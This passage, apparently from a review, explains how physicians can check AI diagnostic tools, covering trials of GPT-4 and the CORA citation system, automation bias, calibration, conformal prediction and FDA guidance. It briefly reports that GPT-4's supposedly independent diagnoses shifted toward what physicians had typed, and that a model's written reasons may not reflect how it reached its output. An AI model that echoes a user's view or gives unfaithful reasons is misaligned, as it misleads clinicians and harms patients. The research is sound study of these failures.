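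Other researchers have assessed whether the reasoning is medically sound. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of DeepSeek R1, found few mistakes in the model's reasoning and called its overall quality excellent. Longer reasoning was more often wrong, and the analysis suggests showing clinicians its length as a warning. But good reasoning and a right answer do not always go together. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer and another in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong one.

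These findings are compatible, because a written reason can be medically sound without accurately describing how the model reached its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's distinction between an explanation and a justification is useful here. Suppose a model writes that the 68-year-old's swollen ankles and enlarged heart favour heart failure. The physician can examine the ankles, look at the X-ray and decide whether the two findings support the diagnosis, even if neither affected the model's output. The sentence may be a good justification, but it is much less useful for discovering that the model copied the physician's own suspicion or relied on a shortcut, since a model can leave that out and still write a convincing paragraph.

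### Radiologists given a diagnosis, a list or an argument

Unfaithful reasons might still improve decisions if a physician can use them as justifications. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

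The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
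|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow the advice. The last column gives this limited support, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They followed it noticeably more often with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

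The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, 94.0% of their diagnoses matched it, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They were right to accept the diagnosis, but if they had relied on the reasoning, they would probably have agreed less often when it was faulty.

Part of the 12.2-point gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists got 94% of these right with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list, 90% with a bare diagnosis and 78% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But this comparison excluded the cases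 where the format most affected the advice, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is promising but limited, because the 30% figure is based on only four cases. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would make fewer errors, perhaps of a different kind.

### How a model finds and cites its sources

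A citation gives the physician a source to check outside the model. Most medical systems that supply citations use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which adds a search to the process described above. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system of this kind for dermatology, and describe it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

1. The developers cut their library into short passages. CORA's library holds 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 published case reports.
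2. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the physician's question in the same way and retrieves the 50 closest passages.
3. A language model judges whether these contain enough information to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to three rounds in total.
4. Another program ranks the passages, and the top ten go to a second language model along with the question. Its instructions are to answer only from these passages and to list the ones it used.

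The search can help a model with cases it never saw in training. On case reports published after the models' training ended, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and that of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA classified its passages as sufficient, fewer than half of the total.

The search selects passages that resemble the question, so it may return some that don't answer it. The second model may misread a passage, or base its answer more on its training than on the passage it cites. A citation is therefore no more certain to be faithful than a written reason, but the physician can open the source and check whether it supports the answer.

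### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

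How physicians treated CORA's advice depended heavily on the citations. The table covers the questions on which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

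Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues describe the typical misleading citation as a source about the right disease or drug that lacks the fact needed to establish the answer. They suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

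The physicians had reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Of the 144 disagreements in the table's first column, CORA was right in 121 and physicians ended up with the right answer in 101, so they would have done better by always switching to CORA's answer. The same is true of the second column, where CORA was right in 50 of 75 and physicians in 40. Physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, though that depends on how accurate CORA was on exam questions.

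The figure of 8 in 23 is also uncertain, because with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already inclined to accept the answer may have read the passage more generously, so the rating may partly be a result of trust rather than a cause of it. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources, from the answer itself or from a second look at the question.

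### Trials with deliberate errors

In two trials, researchers planted errors in a language model's advice to see whether physicians would catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on one of these, a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources as they wished. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted the model.

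Half the physicians could see GPT-4o's six original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of them. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The training evidently did not remove automation bias. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, so it does not show whether training reduced the bias or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

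In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher. The cues were tested together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark accuracy or the case-specific warnings raised the scores.

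The evidence on errors that arise naturally is less clear. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly selected subset, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favors the assistant because the unassisted physicians could not look anything up, and the paper lists the assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI, among its author affiliations.

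The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, with its output hidden from the physician. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the physician could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, but the 38.8% shows how often physicians made the same mistake on their own. Some of the radiologists who agreed with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had probably also reached them on their own, so the agreement rates there overstate how many the model misled.

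### Why physicians with a model can do worse than the model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, yet the model working alone scored higher than the physicians who used it.

Later results are better for physicians. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a subsequent trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved decisions about patient care, and newer evidence that the gains may depend on training physicians or designing the software to work with them. The physicians who used CORA improved by nearly 12 points but did not exceed CORA's own accuracy. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

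This pattern is some evidence against the view that written reasons let physicians catch a model's errors. If they did so reliably, physicians using the model should outperform the model alone, because they would keep its right answers and correct some of its wrong ones. However, all these comparisons use written cases. On a ward, the physician may know something that nobody entered into the model, and that is a better reason to overrule it than a different reading of the same text.

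### What to verify in a cited answer

A physician who reads a cited answer has to check separately whether the medical claim is right and whether it applies to the patient. Suppose a language model advises an antibiotic for the 68-year-old and cites a genuine, current pneumonia guideline that recommends that drug. The guideline supports using the antibiotic for pneumonia, but it doesn't help settle the disputed question of whether this patient has pneumonia or another condition, such as heart failure.

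Before relying on such an answer, the physician should check the following:

- **The patient's details.** Any finding the answer mentions should match the record or the examination, and the answer should not omit one that points the other way.
- **The source's words.** The passage should state what the answer attributes to it. The physician should read the surrounding text, since an exception may follow in the next sentence.
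- **The link between them.** The passage should support this answer over its main rival. For the 68-year-old, that means a source on telling pneumonia from heart failure, together with findings in this patient that meet its criteria.
- **The scope.** The source should be current and should apply to patients of this age, with these other diseases and medicines.

Software can do some of the searching. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into single claims and traces each to a guideline passage. GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first in 75% of cases and among its top three in 91.9%, so a physician should look past the first passage when it doesn't settle the claim. The tool compares the answer only with guidelines, so it could confirm every sentence about pneumonia without showing that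 the 68-year-old has it.

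## What a physician can check without seeing inside the model

A physician can check a model's output against information from outside the model, without understanding the network's weights. If a language model cites a guideline, the physician can compare the answer with the guideline. The physician can also check which patients the developers tested the model on, how often it has been right at the physician's hospital, and what another test shows.

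*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about a model's inner workings than about how to act on its output. They wanted to know the model's limits, which patients it suits, and how much weight to give its output against their own judgement. The AI experts put more emphasis on performance metrics and technical settings. The sample was small, and clinicians' preferences don't show which information would help them catch errors.

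A physician who has just received an output could go through these checks in order:

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Does the patient belong to the population the model was tested on? | Using the model for the wrong patient or purpose |
| Are the inputs complete and current? | An output based on missing, old or wrong data |
| How does the model perform here, and in patients like this one? | Trusting an average that does not apply |
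| How sure is the model? | Treating a close call as a firm diagnosis |
| Does independent evidence agree? | A wrong output for this patient, whatever the cause |

A physician can check the model's inputs and look for independent evidence at the bedside. The other checks depend on figures that the developer or hospital has to supply.

### Whether the model suits this patient

*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's first analysis of the same interviews. Most participants wanted to compare their patient with the model's training population. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and which patients the developers had left out. One clinician gave the example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30.

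The model's intended purpose also has to match the physician's use of it. Mingels and colleagues cite a tool called INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Some people used it to choose the initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. An American College of Radiology article describes a similar shift at Duke University, where clinicians who had got used to a tool for one task began considering it for others.

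Duke's developers responded with a one-page label called Model Facts, which lists a model's purpose, inputs, test results and warnings. The Dutch participants liked its first page best of the three formats they saw, but they also wanted the size of the training population, the exclusion criteria, and the share of patients with each outcome.

The 68-year-old could fail this check because the Michigan network was built for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its test results may not apply to someone who walks into an emergency department mildly short of breath. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a patient can match the test population in age, sex and illness while the X-ray comes from a scanner that the developers never tried.

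### Whether the inputs are complete and current

Physicians can be wrong about what information a model uses. Duke's sepsis model used vital signs, medications, laboratory results and existing diagnoses, but one user thought it also used all the clinical notes. A physician who believed this would assume the output reflected a symptom described only in the notes. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 qualitative studies, found that these systems typically lack contextual knowledge that clinicians have.

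The remedy is to list each input with its value and time. For the 68-year-old, the list might show that the network used an X-ray from a previous admission, or that nobody had entered the temperature.

Missing values are easy to overlook because software often fills them in. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in India and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled each gap with the typical value from the Indian training data. Those seven inputs then contained no information about individual patients, but the models still produced a probability for everyone. Their AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing. The two groups of patients also differed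 in other ways, so the missing values may not explain the whole drop.

Some clinicians explore a model by changing its inputs. Mingels and colleagues interviewed one who would enter 70 as the age of an unusually fit 80-year-old. This shows how much the output depends on age, but it doesn't reliably predict how the fit 80-year-old will fare, because nobody has tested the model on patients with altered ages. Changing inputs is more useful for finding fragile outputs. If changing the temperature by 0.2 degrees, which is within the error of many thermometers, moves the probability of pneumonia from 0.60 to 0.40, the physician should not rely much on either figure.

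### Whether 0.60 means 60%

Physicians also need to know how the model performs at their own hospital. One clinician told Mingels and colleagues that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular question. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good calibration either.

On 61 held-back patients from the Indian hospital, one of Eniolade's models, a logistic regression, had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 but still flagged 14 of the 23 healthy patients because its probabilities were too high.

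To check calibration, a hospital groups past patients by predicted risk and counts how many had the disease. Here are invented results for 1,000 breathless patients:

| Average predicted risk of pneumonia | Patients | Had pneumonia | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 30% | 300 | 51 | 17% |
| 60% | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| 90% | 100 | 81 | 81% |

The model puts patients in the right order, but its probabilities are too high in every row. This could happen if pneumonia is rarer here than where the developers trained it. The *expected calibration error* summarises the table by averaging the gaps between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the number of patients:

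$$0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.13 + 0.2 \times 0.18 + 0.1 \times 0.09 \approx 0.10$$

A physician at this hospital should read the model's 0.60 probability of pneumonia for the 68-year-old as about 0.42. If the remaining probability is split between the other two diagnoses in the same proportions as before, heart failure rises from 0.32 to 0.46 and becomes the most likely diagnosis. The adjusted output would then match the physician's diagnosis without anyone having to explain the network.

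The hospital can correct the display without retraining the network. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression to the model's scores:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}}$$

Here $z$ is the log odds of the original probability, and the hospital chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit its own patients. With $a = -0.73$ and $b = 1$, the formula turns 0.60 into 0.42 and corrects the other three rows. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. Neither method always helps. In Eniolade's tests, isotonic regression cut the logistic regression's calibration error from 0.345 to 0.022, but Platt scaling raised another model's error from 0.031 to 0.307. A hospital therefore has to test the correction on patients other than those it used to fit it.

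Good calibration is not enough either. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Calibration can differ between groups, just as Epic's second sepsis model missed most cases in patients under 34 despite a good overall AUROC.

### Conformal prediction

Even with a well-calibrated 0.60, the physician still needs to know which other diagnoses to keep in mind. *Conformal prediction* turns the probabilities into a list of diagnoses designed to include the true one for a chosen share of patients. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains that the usual version works with any model and needs calibration cases that were not used to train it.

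Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases and will accept a list that omits the true diagnosis for 10% of patients.

1. For each case, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 0.80, the score is 0.20. A high score means the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.70.
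3. For each new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30 (1 minus 0.70).

The model originally assigned the 68-year-old probabilities of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.32 for heart failure and 0.08 for chronic lung disease, so the screen would show "pneumonia or heart failure".

With $n$ calibration cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the hospital takes the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score for their true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis stays on the list. This 90% chance depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case could have swapped places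 with any of the calibration cases without changing the odds.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it doesn't mean that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two listed diagnoses. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Lists that include the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients but only 62% of the black patients would still meet a 90% target overall. In the paper's tests on images of seven skin conditions, the lists included the true diagnosis too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for melanoma, the most dangerous condition in the set.

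A hospital can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases in each. For a 10% error target, the minimum is nine cases per group, but a stable result requires far more.

The list can also be too vague to help, as when it says "pneumonia or heart failure" and the physician was already deciding between those two. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that lists for images of cervical cells reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A list can be too narrow as well. This model has no output for a blood clot in the lung, so its list could never include one.

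### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because the new patients are not interchangeable with the calibration cases. Eniolade's models were set to produce lists that included the right answer for 90% of patients. The lists did so for 80% to 98% of patients at the Indian hospital, but only 21% to 25% in Boston.

The Boston lists showed no sign of this. Four of the five models listed a single answer for at least 80% of patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. The models had trained on a group in which 62.5% had kidney disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston, and probably labelled nearly every Boston patient as having it. This was a deliberate stress test on a small demonstration dataset, so a shift between two ordinary hospitals should usually do less damage. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*,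 on types of pancreatic cancer, reports a milder failure. Four versions of the method had a 95% target on patients from another dataset, and none exceeded about 85%.

New calibration cases can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumour tissue in images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others, where the lists missed their target. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics fixed this. Each hospital would need its own labelled cases and would have to recalibrate if its patients or equipment changed.

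### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A model can give a high probability for an input unlike anything in its training data. If someone uploaded an X-ray of a foot, the three-diagnosis network would still assign probabilities adding up to 1 to pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. To warn the physician, the system needs a separate test of how much the input differs from the training data. The simplest test checks for out-of-range values, such as a child's age in a model for adults. A more complicated test compares the network's numerical summary of an image with its summaries of the training images.

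Another test compares whole groups of patients. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (2025) describes a model that classifies lymphomas by gene activity. A statistical comparison showed that samples from an outside dataset differed from the original ones by more than chance would explain (p = 0.017). On its own, the model misclassified 129 of the 789 outside samples. Conformal prediction marked 112 of those 129 as uncertain, so experts could review them.

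This is a far better result than Eniolade's, perhaps because the lymphoma datasets differed only slightly. A model's uncertainty may be a useful warning when patients are slightly unusual but a poor one when they are very different. The flag's value also depends on how many correct results it marks, since flagging all 789 samples would have caught every error but left every result to be checked.

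It is less clear what the software should do with a warning. Some of the AI experts whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted it to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope, or to show a pop-up. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether the model applied, and others expected busy colleagues to dismiss pop-ups without reading them.

### Models that leave some cases to physicians

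Software can also withhold an uncertain prediction and leave the case to a physician. In 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested this on more than 41,000 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI calculated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that prediction was. When the uncertainty was low, a low probability counted as normal and a high probability meant recalling the woman for more tests. Two radiologists read the rest, as they normally would for every mammogram.

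The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability $p$ for the most suspicious region:

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and is low near 0 or 1 (0.10 at a probability of 0.02). With this measure, the strategy would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, both similar to the usual double reading. It would also have cut radiologists' workload by 38%, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). The study used old mammograms, and in RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure how much reading time the strategy would save.

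Deferral sends the doubtful cases to radiologists, but it also removes their check on cases where the AI is confident. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.02 to a real cancer, the entropy is low and no radiologist looks at the image. A more cautious design has radiologists review some of the negative results. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways to divide liver cancer screening between AI and radiologists. In the best one, radiologists re-examined images in which the AI had found no lesion, and the workload still fell by 54.5%, with no meaningful loss of sensitivity.

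Mehrtens and colleagues warn against using conformal prediction to choose the confident cases by accepting every list with one diagnosis, because the guarantee covers all lists together and doesn't establish how accurate the short ones are. They recommend *selective classification*, which sets a confidence threshold so that the answers above it reach a chosen accuracy. It can need many more calibration cases than conformal prediction, and both methods need those cases to resemble the patients on whom the hospital will use the model.

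### Whether independent evidence agrees

The best check on an output for one patient is often a test that the model did not use. The 68-year-old's physician could measure B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Suppose, for illustration, that the result is five times as common in heart failure as in either of the other conditions. Multiplying the network's 0.32 for heart failure by 5 gives 1.60, while pneumonia stays at 0.60 and chronic lung disease at 0.08. Dividing each by the total of 2.28 gives heart failure 70%, pneumonia 26% and chronic lung disease 4%.

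This check can expose an error whether it came from a shortcut, a missing input or chance, but only if it uses evidence the network has not already used. If the network had already used the BNP result, the calculation would count it twice. A second opinion from someone who looks at the same X-ray is only partly independent, because a hazy lung that misleads the network may mislead a radiologist too.

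### Whether to judge before seeing the output

A physician who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the model's cannot be influenced by it at that stage. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this order improves decisions. Seventy US physicians received written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which produced its own diagnoses, then a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. One group saw GPT-4's diagnoses first, while the other answered using conventional resources before seeing GPT-4's analysis and could then revise their answers.

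| Workflow | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | Not compared |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |

The 3-point difference between the two AI workflows could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They may also have been faster. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, physicians who made their own judgment first took 92 seconds longer per case, which would add about half an hour to a day with 20 such patients.

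Jackson and colleagues found one study that tested the order of advice, and clinicians in it did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which suggestions helped little once physicians had formed a hypothesis.

These results do not show which order is safer when the model is wrong. GPT-4 alone scored about 90% on Everett and colleagues' cases, so agreeing with it usually helped. When physicians judge first, they have a chance to notice a disagreement, and the hospital has a record of their unaided opinion. In the group that judged first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's analysis in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also reports that physicians rarely changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's suggestions.

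The second opinion has to be independent too. Everett and colleagues compared physicians' diagnoses with GPT-4's in 58 cases. When the physician went first, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. GPT-4's answers apparently shifted towards what the physician had typed. Software can prevent this by withholding the physician's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

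### Prompts to reconsider

Another approach is to interrupt the physician when an output looks doubtful. Qazi and colleagues tested the accuracy figure and traffic lights, which raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians can read a traffic light quickly, but reconsidering the output takes longer. The benefit also depends on the warnings appearing in the right cases. On a ward, where errors should be much rarer than in that trial, most warnings could be false alarms.

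*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that prompts meant to make people think carefully can worsen automation bias and add to alert fatigue. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, therefore proposes prompting physicians only in some cases. Greengrass also warns that a confidence display can falsely reassure physicians if it ignores missing data. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

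In another experiment in the review, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than when it was worded as a description of what it had found. Physicians may therefore be more likely to question "features consistent with pneumonia" than "treat for pneumonia".

### What only the hospital can find out

One physician sees too few patients to measure a model's performance. If a model gives ten patients a 0.60 probability of pneumonia and four of them have it, the model may overestimate risk or the difference may be due to chance. Even with the 200 patients in the invented calibration table, the true risk could be anywhere from about 35% to 49%. Most of the clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a model themselves, and they relied on developers and review boards instead. One wanted phases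 like those of drug trials, to make clear when a tool was ready for use.

Before putting a model into use, the hospital can run it on current patients without showing anyone the outputs. Once the diagnoses are known, the hospital can measure sensitivity, specificity and calibration, choose a threshold, and break the results down by age group, ward and scanner. These results should appear on the screen next to the model's output, regardless of what else regulators require the developer to disclose.

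A hospital that sets a pass mark for models should set a minimum for each essential measure rather than add up points, because a total could let confident errors make up for poor accuracy. Eniolade scored the kidney models on eight criteria worth two points each, and none got more than 4 out of 16 in Boston. Two of those points were automatic because the code was public. Four models seem to have earned their other two for giving a single answer to most patients, even though most of those answers were wrong.

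Testing has to continue after launch. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a month for pneumonia and half of them usually have it. If only 35 have it one month, chance is an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would produce a result that low less than once in 500 months. Changes in small groups take much longer to detect. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a year among young adults would need five years to collect 50 cases, so it may have to pool its results with other hospitals.

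Some problems show up before anyone knows the diagnoses. A sudden rise in missing lactate values, or in the share of patients flagged, could mean a laboratory has changed its codes or a new scanner has arrived. To find missed cases, the hospital also has to review a random sample of patients the model did not flag, including any it cleared without a physician.

Physicians contribute by reporting outputs that look wrong and recording why they overrode them. Greengrass wants these reports to go through formal review rather than change the model directly. This is sensible because physicians also override correct advice, and a model that learned from every override would copy their mistakes.

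## What regulators and professional bodies require clinicians to be shown

Several of these checks depend on facts that only the developer has, such as who the test patients were and which inputs the model uses. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gives developers one reason to disclose these facts by exempting some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device, provided that physicians can independently review the basis for its advice. Developers want the exemption because many devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale.

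### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

The exemption covers only software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
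3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on how it interprets the Act, treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a continuous monitor's readings as a pattern. An X-ray is an image, while the radiologist's written report on it is medical information. The network that read the 68-year-old's X-ray therefore fails the first criterion, regardless of what else it shows the physician. A program that used the radiologist's report, vital signs and laboratory results could pass, and would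 be exempt if it also met the other criteria.

### What independent review involves

For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- **Intended use:** the purpose, the intended user and the intended patients.
- **Inputs:** what information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Method, data and validation:** a plain-language account of the general approach (an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, for example), the patients behind the data, and the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance varies or is unknown.
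- **This patient's unknowns:** relevant facts about the patient, with a warning if an input is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The first three items describe the model, and only the last concerns the patient. The recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary, so a developer cannot cite a trade secret as a reason to ignore them. The FDA adds that physicians will understand the software's recommendation better if they can see how it applied its logic to the patient.

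One of the guidance's examples lists treatment options for kidney failure. It passes because it identifies the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and flags missing information. MYCIN's printed rules offered something close to this.

Another example is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It fails for three reasons. The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record. Physicians cannot see whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups. They also cannot tell which key variables influenced the recommendation.

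The third reason comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual output. But the FDA bases its conclusion on all three reasons together, so it is unclear whether a tool that disclosed everything except the key variables would fail. A developer could presumably supply those variables as a chart of Shapley values. The guidance includes no test of whether such a chart is faithful to the model, and it does not call for evidence that physicians catch more errors with it, although it notes that some developers may need usability tests. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. The recommendations are also not binding, and a developer can satisfy the Act in another way.

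### Why software for urgent decisions fails

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Its examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm. The Epic Sepsis Model seems to fit that description, though the guidance names no commercial products.

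The guidance does not define "time-critical". In its examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device, while a longer-term prediction can escape enforcement. Software that uses daily readings to predict a hospital admission for heart failure also counts as time-critical, even though a clinician might have days to respond. Yet software that lists guideline-based options for adults with pneumonia symptoms can be exempt, although pneumonia can also be urgent. A developer of software for breathless emergency patients would struggle to tell from these examples whether the software counted as time-critical.

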